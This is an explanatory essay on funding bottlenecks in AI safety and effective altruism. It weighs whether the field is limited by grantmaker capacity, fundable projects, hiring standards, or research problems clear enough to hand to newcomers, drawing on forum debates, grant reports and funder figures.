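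Alfrink also pointed to the grants made by EA Funds, the group of funds that includes the Long-Term Future Fund. Most seemed to him to be safe choices that needed little checking, even though established organisations needed money least. The explanation for one payout suggested that the recipients might spend it on childcare and better electronics. He wrote that he would be very surprised if every established organisation made better use of an extra dollar than every new one.

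He considered another explanation, that funders had examined the new organisations and judged them too weak, perhaps to protect the movement's reputation. He thought the truth was probably a mixture of the two. He also suspected that standards were too high, but argued that funders couldn't apply any standard accurately if they had no time to look at the projects.

Alfrink gave no independent evidence that his 10 to 20 organisations were good, and an organisation that wants money and staff may still be a poor use of both. The second start-up's story supports him well, because the funder itself blamed a lack of capacity. The first start-up's story is more ambiguous, since a funder without the right expertise would not necessarily decide better with more staff of the same kind. His evidence from EA Funds was also out of date. A reader noticed that it came from August 2018, and that the next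 two sets of grants had included less established projects. Another reader thought the earlier caution mostly reflected how little time one manager had.

### What funders and other readers replied

The manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supports projects that help the movement itself, disagreed most clearly. The fund had just held its first open round and received far fewer applications than expected, so the manager would have had time to vet more. The fund financed about a quarter of them. About half were clearly not good enough, and the remaining quarter seemed borderline. The manager often looked into those further, and each time this confirmed the first impression. The fund instead lacked mentoring and active efforts to find projects. A year later the manager said all of this was "sadly still true", with about 12 applications per round.

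This is good evidence that the Meta Fund had enough evaluators for the applications it received, but weaker evidence that the rejected projects were bad, because the same person formed the first impression and checked it. The manager also said other areas were different, and the reply doesn't show whether there were good founders who hadn't applied.

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving partly agreed with Alfrink. The funder had already made many of the easy grants, and each new one needed more work. Sometimes the staff didn't know the people or found the case confusing. Some teams were inexperienced and needed advice. Others were aiming at something the funder didn't value, and the two sides had to talk until one changed its mind. Often someone had only a vague idea and needed help developing it, making a plan and finding colleagues all at once.

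On this account, a shortage of evaluators can't be sharply separated from a shortage of good projects. A vague proposal might become a good project after 40 hours of an experienced person's help. A funder who can't spare those hours sees a weak proposal and will say, truthfully, that it lacks good ones. The grantmaker reached a conclusion close to Alfrink's remedy, that training more experienced grantmakers and mentors for new projects should be a priority. But the grantmaker also suspected that lowering the bar would be bad for the world and couldn't easily explain why, so outsiders had no way to check the claim.

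Another reader asked how to become such a grantmaker, and guessed that funders couldn't make use of more of them anyway. The answer was that funders probably were limited by how many grantmakers they could manage, mentor and vet. They apparently had the same problem as the employers who couldn't supervise more junior staff.

Jan Kulveit, who had written one of the posts Alfrink was answering, thought both of Alfrink's explanations were partly right. But for projects on AI alignment and the long-term future, he believed the scarcest input was the time of senior people with good judgement and knowledge of the subject. An evaluator who doesn't know the field has to ask them, and even junior experts hesitate to endorse an ambitious or complicated plan. There are few senior experts, and they are busy with other work, so adding staff at the funders would help less than one might expect. Kulveit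 was designing a system, partly modelled on academic peer review, to make better use of each expert's time. Another suggestion was for junior evaluators to decide what they could and pass on only the hard cases.

The decision on Turner's grant depended on researchers outside the fund, which closely fits Kulveit's account. Additional evaluators like Habryka would have had to consult the same researchers.

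### The comparison with venture capital

One commenter doubted that evaluators need so much expertise. Venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in the fields they invest in. They judge companies largely by their founders, and many of the effective altruist funders the commenter had spoken to judged projects the same way. Complex research might need an expert evaluator, but most proposals the commenter had seen did not.

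Another reader urged grantmakers to defer to each other less, asking what would happen to Silicon Valley if it had only one venture capital fund. Such deference in effect turned the four applications from Alfrink's second start-up into one. An organiser of the EA Angel Group, a network of individual donors, said the group had received too few proposals and had spent about five months trying to talk to another funder about sharing them. One objection to sharing is that someone might fund projects that a careful evaluator had rightly rejected. The organiser thought no evaluator was accurate enough to justify that worry, since successful investors regularly turn down companies that later become worth billions.

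The comparison with venture capital works best for events, websites and services, where a capable founder can adjust the plan as customers or participants react, and less well for alignment theory. An investor loses at most the money invested, whereas a charitable project can damage other people's work. Investors can also watch sales figures, while Karnofsky noted that even deciding whether a grant is going well usually takes subjective judgement. Venture capital shows that funders could often do without subject experts, but they would still need time to assess founders, which takes Habryka 5 to 10 hours when he doesn't know them.

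### Evidence that would settle it

The amount of vetting a funder needs depends on its standards. As one reader put it, a funder with no standards needs no evaluators, while one with impossibly high standards would find nothing to support however many it hired. Standards also change over time. The Long-Term Future Fund once approved projects with an average score between 2.0 and 2.5, but a later analysis by the fund put the threshold at 2.9.

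A funder could separate the explanations by collecting a few facts about its applicants:

| What the funder could do | Too few evaluators | Too few good projects | Standards too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully assess the applications it had no time for | Many pass | Few pass | Few pass |
| Add good evaluators and keep the same standards | Many more grants | Few more grants | Few more grants |
| Follow the projects it assessed and narrowly rejected | Most do clearly worse than funded ones | Most do clearly worse than funded ones | Many do about as well as funded ones |

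The first test would take the fewest resources. Suppose a funder has 50 unresolved applications and spends 7.5 hours on each, or 375 hours in total. If ten turn out to be good, each took 37.5 hours to find, which seems reasonable when the average grant in the 2019 round was about $40,000. If only one is good, finding it took all 375 hours, and the funder would probably do better to look for founders or help them improve their plans. A reader of Alfrink's post asked funders for roughly this information, namely what share of applications were clearly good enough, clearly not, or impossible to judge in the time available. Only the Meta Fund's manager gave figures in the thread.

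Later evidence from the Long-Term Future Fund supports a mixed answer. Its November 2020 grant report says applications had tripled since the previous round and high-quality ones had doubled, probably because of better outreach. So the managers had been missing good projects partly because the fund had too little publicity. But outreach also made vetting harder, because the share of applications that were high-quality fell by about a third.

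The following month, in answers to readers' questions, Habryka said the Long-Term Future Fund couldn't evaluate a larger organisation well enough to justify giving it $1 million a year, or even $500,000. Another manager, Adam Gleave, said there were a reasonable number of people he might be happy to appoint, but that the fund hadn't added them mainly because a bigger team is harder to coordinate. Evaluation therefore did limit the fund, but for a different reason from the one Habryka had given in 2019. Money also limited it, since three grants of $500,000 a year would have used almost the whole budget. The billions in Alfrink's first premise were therefore not available to every funder.

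The two shortages can also make each other worse. Alfrink later applied to the Meta Fund with a project he thought had a 20% chance of being funded, and was rejected without being given reasons. He calculated that the rejection contained about 0.3 bits of information, which is right, since an outcome with an 80% probability carries log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32 bits. Habryka agreed that funders give little feedback, usually because they lack time. Applicants who aren't told what was wrong can't easily improve, so the next round contains fewer good projects than it might have.

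Alfrink returned to the subject in 2021, proposing that funders make small first grants quickly, talk to each grantee about once a month and stop paying when they lose confidence. Gleave had seen a similar benefit in grants for independent work, which let people whom employers consider risky build a track record. Such trials would show how good unknown applicants are, but Habryka estimated that each grant cost about $2,000 to administer, and the fund's minimum grant was $10,000. Trials for 50 applicants would therefore cost about $600,000, roughly two-thirds of what the managers recommended in the whole 2019 round. That is a lot to spend on information that a few hundred hours of interviews and reference checks might provide, unless many of the 50 also did useful work during the trial.

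## The dispute over a shortage of AI safety grantmakers

By 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund was handling about four times as many applications as in 2020, but it still relied on people who assessed grants alongside other jobs. Asya Bergal, who became its chair in February 2021, later explained in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* why it couldn't keep up. In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. Its acceptance rate rose from 16% to 30%, which suggests that the extra applications were not mostly weak, although the fund may also have been less strict while money was plentiful.

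Managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund, and EA Funds, which ran it, had one full-time employee. Bergal had let people apply at any time instead of in three yearly rounds. She thought this brought in good projects that other funders would have missed, but it also gave busy part-time managers hundreds of separate deadlines. The median applicant in 2022 and early 2023 waited 29 days for an answer. The mean wait over a longer period was 54 days, raised by a few very long waits.

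Bergal's own time was the scarcest resource. She assigned the applications, tracked the deadlines and checked recommendations that only one manager had looked at. She spent far longer on a new manager's recommendations than on an experienced one's. Suppose a chair has eight hours a week for checking, and needs 15 minutes for an experienced manager's recommendation and an hour for a newcomer's. The chair can check 32 recommendations a week from experienced managers but only eight from newcomers, however many newcomers the fund appoints. Bergal had tried appointing people she considered weaker, but this made her backlog worse because she couldn't tell how far to trust their summaries and so read the applications herself.

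Readers thought a different structure would help. SoGive, a small group that had run its own grants programme, let junior staff do most of the assessment and found that senior staff rarely wanted to revive applications the juniors had rejected. But SoGive had 26 applicants, compared with the fund's nearly a thousand a year. A former manager of the fund wanted it to hire people with more time and less expertise, because busy part-timers still favoured applicants they already knew and avoided large grants to new organisations.

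The Long-Term Future Fund also ran short of money. In September 2023 it said that it could be an unusually good time to donate (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023). By 2025 it was making only 20 grants a year. In August 2026 EA Funds replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, as Bergal had suggested for the old fund.

### Thirty to sixty people

The claim that the whole field lacks grantmakers became prominent in 2026. Julian Hazell had just spent two and a half years making AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving when he wrote *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026). He estimated that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs. He said he had low confidence in this estimate, which had taken him 20 minutes.

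His best evidence comes from his own work, where he regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals get rejected or wait longer than they should have, mainly because nobody had time to evaluate them. His team often had promising ideas for new projects that it never explored. He also argued that more grantmakers would attract more money, since donors give more readily when someone can find good uses for it.

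Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had a similar experience. It roughly tripled its staff, and its annual grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team judged that each dollar had done about as much good as before. If a shortage of good projects had been the limit, one would expect the additional grants to be worse. However, the team was evaluating its own recent grants, and it can take years to learn whether safety research is useful.

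In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser made the claim more forcefully in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Coefficient Giving planned to give about $1 billion that year, which he expected to come from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, with more from other donors. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in their first year, and plausibly over $100 million, and that without them the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving routinely hired fewer people than it had planned in its hiring rounds, and it had just extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

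The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, provides a rough check on these numbers. The figures below are for 1 November 2026. Many are estimates, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The last column is simple division.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | 2026 dollars per staff member |
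|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 232 | $1bn | 75 | $13m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250m | 3 | $83m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | No figure | $200m | 18 | $11m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | No figure | $100m | 11 | $9m |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | No figure | $100m | 12 | $8m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 88 | $64m | 10 | $6m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45m | 2 | $23m |
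| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | No figure | $40m | 1 | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 27 | $20m | 2 | $10m |
| BlueDot Impact | About $0 | About 0 | $11m | 1 | $11m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | No figure | $10m | 2 | $5m |
| Manifund | $6m | 144 | $8m | 2 | $4m |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | 20 | $4m | 1 | $4m |

The expected total for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, roughly three times the recorded total for 2025. The staff add up to 140, but this includes a share of each funder's operations and communications people. Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI-focused teams and Longview has 10 in its AI programme, so these two alone have 53. Hazell's range therefore looks a little low for late 2026, unless many of those people don't investigate grants. His broader point still holds, since even 100 grantmakers would each be responsible for about $18 million.

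About $527 million of Coefficient Giving's planned $1 billion was publicly visible by mid-October. Its public database listed about $287 million of catastrophic-risk grants for 2026, and Manifund found another $240 million in three announced grants that the database omits, including $160 million to one organisation, Resolution. The database lags by months, so Coefficient Giving may still meet its target.

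### Why finding a founder takes so long

Funders distinguish between passive grantmaking, which means assessing incoming proposals, and active grantmaking, which means looking for gaps and founders. In passive grantmaking, staff often reshape the plan, but the applicant has already chosen the problem, drafted a plan and found at least some of the team. An active grantmaker has to do much of that work and may then find that nobody suitable wants to run the project.

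Suppose a grantmaker needs 50 hours to assess a proposal for $1 million, and 400 hours to try to start a new organisation (100 to study the gap, 200 to find a founder and 100 to plan and check the project). Half of these attempts fail, so each success takes 800 hours on average and leads to a first grant of $2 million. In a 1,600-hour working year, the grantmaker could give away $32 million passively, by assessing proposals, or $4 million actively, by starting organisations. If staff time is scarce and money isn't, active grantmaking is the better use of the year only if each dollar does more than eight times as much good as a dollar granted passively.

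That could happen, because some of the passive grants would have found another funder, and a successful new organisation can absorb much larger grants later with little extra work. Hazell's favourite example is MATS, which received $250,000 from Coefficient Giving in 2019, when it was a side project with no permanent full-time staff.

The difference between the two kinds of grantmaking also makes Muehlhauser's $30 million harder to interpret. He told a commenter that, on his team at least, new staff would probably spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking. On the invented numbers, someone who worked that way would move far less than $30 million unless the new organisations were very large. Some may be that large, since in September Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations. It offers from $200,000 for a new idea to more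 than $200 million for a project ready to expand.

The most important open question in the debate is whether active grantmaking works. One commenter thought the field had plenty of money but few strong applicants, so more grantmakers would be valuable only if they could create good projects. If they couldn't, the commenter wrote, some existing grantmakers should run projects themselves. The commenter expected active grantmaking to be hard, because most attempts to build up a field are, and wanted to see its track record.

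Muehlhauser reported strong success so far, and 80,000 Hours describes some cases. Coefficient Giving funded two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers, and its grantmaker thought it would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly. Hazell persuaded a policy institute to start a fellowship it had been considering. Grantmakers chose which successes to describe, and Hazell says many of the best are too sensitive to publish. Nobody has published how many attempts fail or how many hours a typical success takes, so this objection remains unanswered.

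### The money from AI companies

Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety within several years. Much of the new money would come from AI companies and their staff. Anthropic's shares were not publicly traded then, but Anthropic (2026) has since announced that its initial public offering closed on 20 November at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the status of the promised donations three days later, when the shares closed at $87.64.

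| Source | Estimated value | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74bn at $87.64 a share | No timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23bn at about $95 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those pledges | $53bn at about $95 | No separate date |
| Seven co-founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112bn at $83 | Up to a year before they can sell all their shares; the pledges are not binding |

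Excluding the co-founders' pledges, the total at $87.64 was about $144 billion. None of these commitments is specifically for AI safety. If 1% went to it, that would be $1.4 billion, more than Coefficient Giving plans to give in 2026, though donors could spread it over many years. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which let them take the tax deduction immediately and have no deadline for passing the money on.

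Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that wealth from AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Her estimate covers every cause, and Anthropic's donors may well prefer global health. Smith expected Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new wealth. By November, the OpenAI Foundation had publicly named three people working on AI resilience and still hadn't published a list of the more than $130 million in grants it had said in June it was finalising.

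The money could also shrink before anyone spends it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people who knew the field how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One cited a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude but would have guessed higher. That fall would cut the $144 billion to about $29 billion. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, suspected that existing donors such as Moskovitz also had much of their wealth in AI, in which case several sources of funding would shrink together.

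Some organisations can't take money from AI companies. METR told Transformer, for *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. A large donation from Anthropic's founders would therefore leave METR just as dependent on other donors. Advisers will have to work out who can accept which money, which also takes staff time.

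### Why not hire the people who apply?

The blogger Scott Alexander asked Hazell why funders short of grantmakers didn't hire from the many bright young people who wanted such jobs. Hazell answered that the main shortage was of fairly senior people, with perhaps six or more years of experience, who could manage others and set strategy. Funders were also cautious because a bad grant does more damage than a bad research paper and is harder to check quickly, while a manager can review a paper before it goes out. He added that Coefficient Giving had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

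Alexander returned to this in a comment on Muehlhauser's post, arguing that funders who wanted six years of experience should say so in the advert. Otherwise, he said, thousands of people would put a lot of effort into applications that nobody would take seriously. For this reason, he had stopped encouraging friends to apply. Muehlhauser, who hires some people straight from university, disagreed with the six-year figure and said that several such recruits had soon directed a lot of funding. Hazell then clarified that seniority wasn't required.

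Coefficient Giving later told rejected applicants that it had received more than 1,500 applications for these jobs. One applicant posted the email and concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary, and other commenters accused Coefficient Giving of caring mostly about status. But these jobs, like others in AI safety, were hard to fill because of the employer's standard, not a lack of interest.

Another reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't offer the job to the runner-up. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but that it never hired below its bar, partly because "managers’ time is also scarce and high opportunity cost". That explanation fits poorly with his other figures. If a manager could personally make $30 million of grants in 1,600 hours, spending 200 of those hours supervising a weaker recruit would delay $3.75 million of grants. Even a recruit who made only $10 million of grants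 would be worth hiring, unless many of those grants were bad.

Bergal's experience is a better defence of the high hiring standard, because weak evaluators took up so much of her time that they slowed the fund down. Caleb Parikh, then the only full-time employee of EA Funds, drew a more useful lesson from similar experiments. He became less keen to hire people close to the bar but keener to create junior jobs and add managers. Muehlhauser had mentioned "several reasons" for the high standard, but nobody in the thread supplied the others when a reader asked for them. Coefficient Giving's explanation of why it can't hire every bright applicant doesn't show why it couldn't hire a few more.

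### Organisations that could take the money now

Alexander also doubted that millions of dollars had to go unspent. He named Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell as organisations that he thought could absorb an extra $10 million. He argued that Coefficient Giving could fund them without hiring anyone if it believed in its mission.

Muehlhauser declined to discuss individual groups but gave four reasons why a good one might still need money. It might want to depend less on Coefficient Giving. Its next project might be useful, but not useful enough to fund. It might have found new uses for money since its last grant that nobody has had time to review. Or it might be waiting its turn for a renewal. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five groups Alexander named, most of them within the past year.

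The reply explains how the funding gaps could exist, but only the last two reasons involve a lack of grantmakers. An organisation that wants other donors would still want them if Coefficient Giving doubled its staff. Without knowing how many groups fall under each reason, outsiders can't tell whether Alexander found evidence for or against the shortage. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving share this information with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which might then fund the groups that were only waiting. Even $10 million for each of the five would use only 5% of the planned $1 billion, so the example doesn't show that the rest would be easy to place.

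### Twenty-eight workers to each grantmaker

One commenter also questioned the shortage by comparing the number of grantmakers with the size of the field. The commenter extrapolated from McAleese's count to estimate about 1,400 full-time workers, and assumed 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 workers for each. If a typical organisation has ten people, each grantmaker would be responsible for about three organisations. The commenter added that many of these people work for companies or governments and need no grants, and that renewing an established group's grant should be quick, then asked what the calculation was missing.

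A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, thought 1,400 was both too low and the wrong number to use. The grantmaker argued that the workload depends on how many people could do useful work if funded, and that active grantmaking brings new people into the field. Renewals can also involve real work, such as helping a grantee plan or recruit. The commenter wasn't convinced, arguing that almost anyone could in theory work on AI safety, so the number of people who could be funded has no obvious limit, and that a ratio of one to one would plainly be absurd.

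Grantmakers were right that the size of the existing workforce is a poor measure of their workload, but they didn't offer a better one, such as the number of grants. Coefficient Giving's 232 grants in 2025 come to about five for each of the 43 people now on its AI teams, although it had fewer staff then. BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by November, nearly all of them in 2026, with the equivalent of about one person working on them. Its average grant was about $7,000 and Coefficient Giving's was about $1.8 million, so one would expect a large difference in care. Still, five grants a year leaves a lot of time for other things, and Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time on work other than grantmaking, such as advising grantees and hiring. Funders can make many grants with very few people if they accept knowing less about each, so the shortage is of time for careful assessment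 and active searching.

### Part-time evaluators and quicker decisions

Some commenters proposed this. One asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. The only person who replied directly had the impression that AI safety funders had already become less strict about investigations over the past year. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September, also says that the organization now makes decisions faster.

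There are reasons not to relax vetting too much. As 80,000 Hours points out, a proposal that nobody has funded may have been rejected by several people who knew something bad about it. Another commenter thought Coefficient Giving's old grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight. Legal and administrative work also rises with the number of grants, whatever their size. But nobody in the dispute compared the harm from a few more bad grants with the harm from leaving money unspent for a year. That comparison would settle how much vetting is worthwhile.

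The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses temporary grantmakers, an alternative that takes less grantmaker time. Alexander, who has sometimes been one of them, argued that if this method works, Coefficient Giving should be able to use it too, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop using it. In the fund's main 2026 round, 12 part-time evaluators recommended $63 million across 115 grants, or about $5 million per evaluator. If they had all worked full-time for two months, that would be two person-years of work, or more than $30 million per person-year. This figure overstates their efficiency because it leaves out the ten staff who run the process and build its software.

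Muehlhauser's main answer is that temporary evaluators don't do active grantmaking. That is a good reason to want permanent staff, but it does little to explain why applications should wait. Hazell had seen plausible proposals turned down for lack of time, and temporary evaluators could assess such proposals. Muehlhauser also had information that made him doubt some of the fund's grants. Nobody has compared the results of the two methods. Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, seems to think part-time evaluation is worth using, since he provided $29 million of the $63 million.

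The round also had serious problems. It closed in April, but the recommendations didn't come out until the end of September. The head of the company that runs it admitted to confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and some applicants whom evaluators had recommended received no money through the fund. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July, uses a similar system with 15 part-time evaluators, and its first round was expected to distribute about $45 million. Part-time evaluators can allocate tens of millions of dollars, but someone still has to organise them and settle disputes about what to fund.

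### Whether hiring can keep pace with money

Another criticism is that, although there are too few grantmakers, hiring more cannot solve the problem. If a person has to judge every project in advance, the amount a funder can give grows only as fast as its staff. If the money grew tenfold, tripling the number of grantmakers would still leave far too few to allocate it.

In a comment on Hazell's post, Chen asked what would happen if funding tripled every year. Hazell was worried too. Coefficient Giving's staff working on catastrophic risks had only doubled between 2019 and 2022, and its programme staff had grown by a factor of 2 to 2.5 over the next three years, or at most 36% a year. If funding tripled annually while staff grew by 36%, the amount per grantmaker would more than double each year, rising from Chen's estimate of $10 million to nearly $50 million after two years.

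However, grants can also grow. The $160 million for Resolution probably didn't take a hundred times as much work as a grant of $1.6 million. A funder can therefore spend far more with the same staff if there are organisations able to use very large grants, but most AI safety organisations are still small. Paying for results instead of judging plans would also save labour, and some funders have begun to try new methods of this kind. The labour argument is right about small grants to unknown people and about starting new organisations, where the hours don't fall much as the sums rise, but it is much weaker for large grants to established groups.

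### Recruiters as witnesses

The people who made the case for a shortage were mostly trying to fill the jobs they described. Muehlhauser's post was an appeal for applicants, and Hazell was about to join the Astralis Foundation, another funder. 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. A former Coefficient Giving employee wrote its career review, which drew on interviews with Coefficient Giving's staff. 80,000 Hours disclosed all this and said that other major funders had told it the same thing. Recruiters have a reason to make a job sound important, but they also see which proposals go unread, so their descriptions of delays deserve more weight than their forecasts of what a new colleague would achieve.

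The funders' later lack of advertised vacancies fits a shortage of managers better than a shortage of applicants. On 15 October, five months after Muehlhauser's appeal, Coefficient Giving's careers page had no open jobs. Two weeks later, Manifund found none at Longview, Macroscopic or Astralis, although all of them accepted expressions of interest. The May round may have filled the most urgent posts, or the teams may have needed time to train their new hires. Coefficient Giving's careers page also directed would-be founders to Project Tailwind, so the field's largest funder was seeking new projects without advertising for anyone to assess them.

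## Whether there are enough well-defined research problems

Some people think the main limit on AI safety's growth is a shortage of problems that an experienced researcher can hand to a beginner. In their view, this shortage is why mentors and jobs are scarce, so more mentors or grantmakers would achieve little until someone finds more of these problems.

GiveWell had a similar difficulty in 2013, when it sometimes couldn't hire because it had no suitable work to assign. In the invented field with 400 applicants and 100 jobs, suppose researchers have only 60 problems ready to hand out each year. The field would then gain 60 researchers a year, even if it added more mentors, money or jobs. An employer with nothing to assign advertises fewer jobs, and a mentor with no project to offer takes fewer fellows, so to most observers the lack of problems would look like a lack of jobs or mentors.

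### What makes a problem easy to hand over

Newcomers can take on a research problem if someone outside the field can understand it, one person can work on it without waiting for others, other people can check the answer, and the answer would plausibly help make AI safer.

Important questions seldom start out with all four. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers can rely on measures such as machine unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, to keep working over time. That question is too broad for a three-month project. A newcomer could start within days on a narrower one, such as how much further training on unrelated text it takes before the model can again answer questions about the facts it unlearned.

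Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) gives an example of the opposite kind, which came from Ben Garfinkel. He asked in what ways AI might plausibly develop, from steady improvement to a sudden leap, and how the best policies would differ between them.

| Property | How long does unlearning last? | How might AI develop? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The researcher can name the model, the facts and the test in advance | Garfinkel thought terms such as "AGI" and "recursive self-improvement" were still too vague |
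| Separable | One person can do the whole experiment | The answer depends on technology, economics and politics all at once |
| Checkable | Anyone with the model can repeat it | Leading thinkers had trouble even explaining their views to one another |
| Plausibly useful | Developers learn whether to trust the safeguard | Governments learn which policies help in which future |

The question about AI's development may well matter more, though it is much harder to hand over. Researchers who choose problems for their clarity can end up with many correct results that nobody needs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks something like this has happened in alignment research. In its view, researchers struggle to identify the most critical problems, so they drift towards ones that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others.

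### Untangling the questions in AI policy

When Flynn wrote his essay in September 2017, he had handled recruitment at the Future of Humanity Institute for more than a year and was managing its AI strategy programme. AI strategy is the study of how humanity should handle the arrival of advanced AI. He thought the field consisted largely of questions like Garfinkel's, and he made up the term "disentanglement research" for the work of making them clear enough for others to study. His main example of someone good at this work was the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

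Flynn expected that a few people would first untangle the large questions, leaving narrower ones for economists, lawyers and experts on China. Their answers would point to particular policies, and only then could large numbers of people work on getting governments and companies to adopt them. In 2017 nobody knew, for instance, whether governments should build national AI laboratories or hold developers strictly liable for accidents, and laws are hard to reverse. Most people who wanted to work in the area, including extremely talented ones, would therefore have to wait. He advised them to build careers in influential places, especially government, so they could act quickly later.

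Flynn couldn't say how to find more people able to do the untangling. He had tried it himself and failed, and had watched cleverer people struggle. The only sign of talent he knew of was having done it well before, so he suggested that readers pick a question and see how they did. If nobody can recognise the skill in advance, a training programme can hardly select for it. Flynn also described a smaller shortage of operations staff and institutions. One of his reviewers connected the two problems, saying that the field urgently needed new institutions but that nobody could know which ones to build until more basic questions had been answered.

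Some reviewers doubted that this kind of research was so central. Flynn thought their real disagreement with him was about how many concrete questions were still open and how much the answers would help. If there were many, newcomers could have started on them right away. A commenter added that waiting has a downside, because other people who care less about getting the policy right will advise governments in the meantime and gain influence by doing so. Experience may also be more useful than theory here, since someone who has worked in a ministry for ten years can often see within minutes what is wrong with a clever outsider's model of it.

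Flynn has since marked the essay as one he no longer endorses. GovAI's fellowship alone now takes dozens of people a year, so AI policy can use many more newcomers than when he wrote it. This may be because researchers have clarified enough of the large questions, or because governments started to act and needed advice whether or not those questions were clear.

### Work for a thousand people

Nick Beckstead, then a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, compared effective altruism with Teach For America in an 80,000 Hours podcast before Todd did. He said the movement had no "scalable use of a lot of people", and that earning to give was the closest thing to one. He didn't think it needed 2,000 people working on AI strategy, and preferred to find good uses for the people it already had.

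Alex Lawsen heard the episode when 80,000 Hours repeated it. In *Can the EA community copy Teach for America?* (2019), he proposed a search for "Task Y", something useful that people could do without changing careers. It should stay effective as more people did it, and they should be able to see the good they were doing. Lawsen had become a teacher through the British version of Teach For America, and many of his fellow trainees had joined only because the commitment was just two years. He worried, though, that an easy task might satisfy people who would otherwise have gone on to do more.

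Readers suggested donating, editing Wikipedia, translating and volunteering at events. None of these would have given an aspiring AI safety researcher a research problem to work on. One commenter later concluded that the movement's needs were too varied for a single Task Y, but that narrower fields might each have one.

Kulveit's *What to do with people?* (2019) offered a more general answer two weeks after Lawsen's post. He wanted leading people to divide each large problem into parts and find someone to take charge of each part, who would then divide it again. He thought the movement relied too much on prioritisation, which in its extreme form means finding the most important problem and the best person to work on it. Hundreds of similar graduates then apply for the same research job at Open Philanthropy while much other work goes undone. GovAI's core researchers, for example, could work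 on the top problems on their agenda themselves and encourage affiliates, or participants in AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers, to take the rest.

Kulveit saw several objections: some tasks might be impossible to divide, large structures are hard to steer, and few people know how to build such structures. He was not very worried about the first, because people routinely divide practical problems successfully, but he warned that dividing them takes real intellectual work and that there are no ready-made recipes for it.

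### How far splitting can go

Some invented numbers show why Kulveit's proposal is attractive, and what could go wrong with it. Suppose an experienced researcher needs a month to split a question into five smaller ones, and three rounds of splitting produce problems that a newcomer can solve in six months each:

problems = 5 × 5 × 5 = 125

months of splitting = 1 + 5 + 25 = 31

The 125 problems contain 750 months of work for newcomers, so an experienced person creates about 24 months of work for others with each month of their own time.

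But solving one of these problems helps only if all three splits that led to it were sound. If each split has an 80% chance of being sound, about 64 of the 125 problems are worth solving on average, because 0.8³ is about 51%. At 50%, only about 16 are, and the people working on the other 109 each waste six months without knowing it. Splitting therefore works well only in a field that people understand.

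Charlie Steiner's *How to turn money into AI safety?* (2021) started a debate about what sort of field AI safety was. Steiner didn't think talent was the limit, and focused on training, vetting and the number of research groups. He concluded that new groups wouldn't need more "visions", meaning single agendas set by a leader. He argued that an engineering project needs a plan that everyone follows, but early research needs colleagues who trust one another and work well together. He added that established institutes already employed people working on many different things.

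A reader called John disagreed. He thought AI safety was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers hadn't yet settled which questions to ask or how to answer them, so nobody could write its textbook or say which skills its training programmes should teach. In his view, existing organisations couldn't take many more people because they didn't understand the problem well enough to split it into parts that people could work on side by side. Working out how to split it was part of their purpose. In terms of the invented numbers, he thought the chance of a sound split was low.

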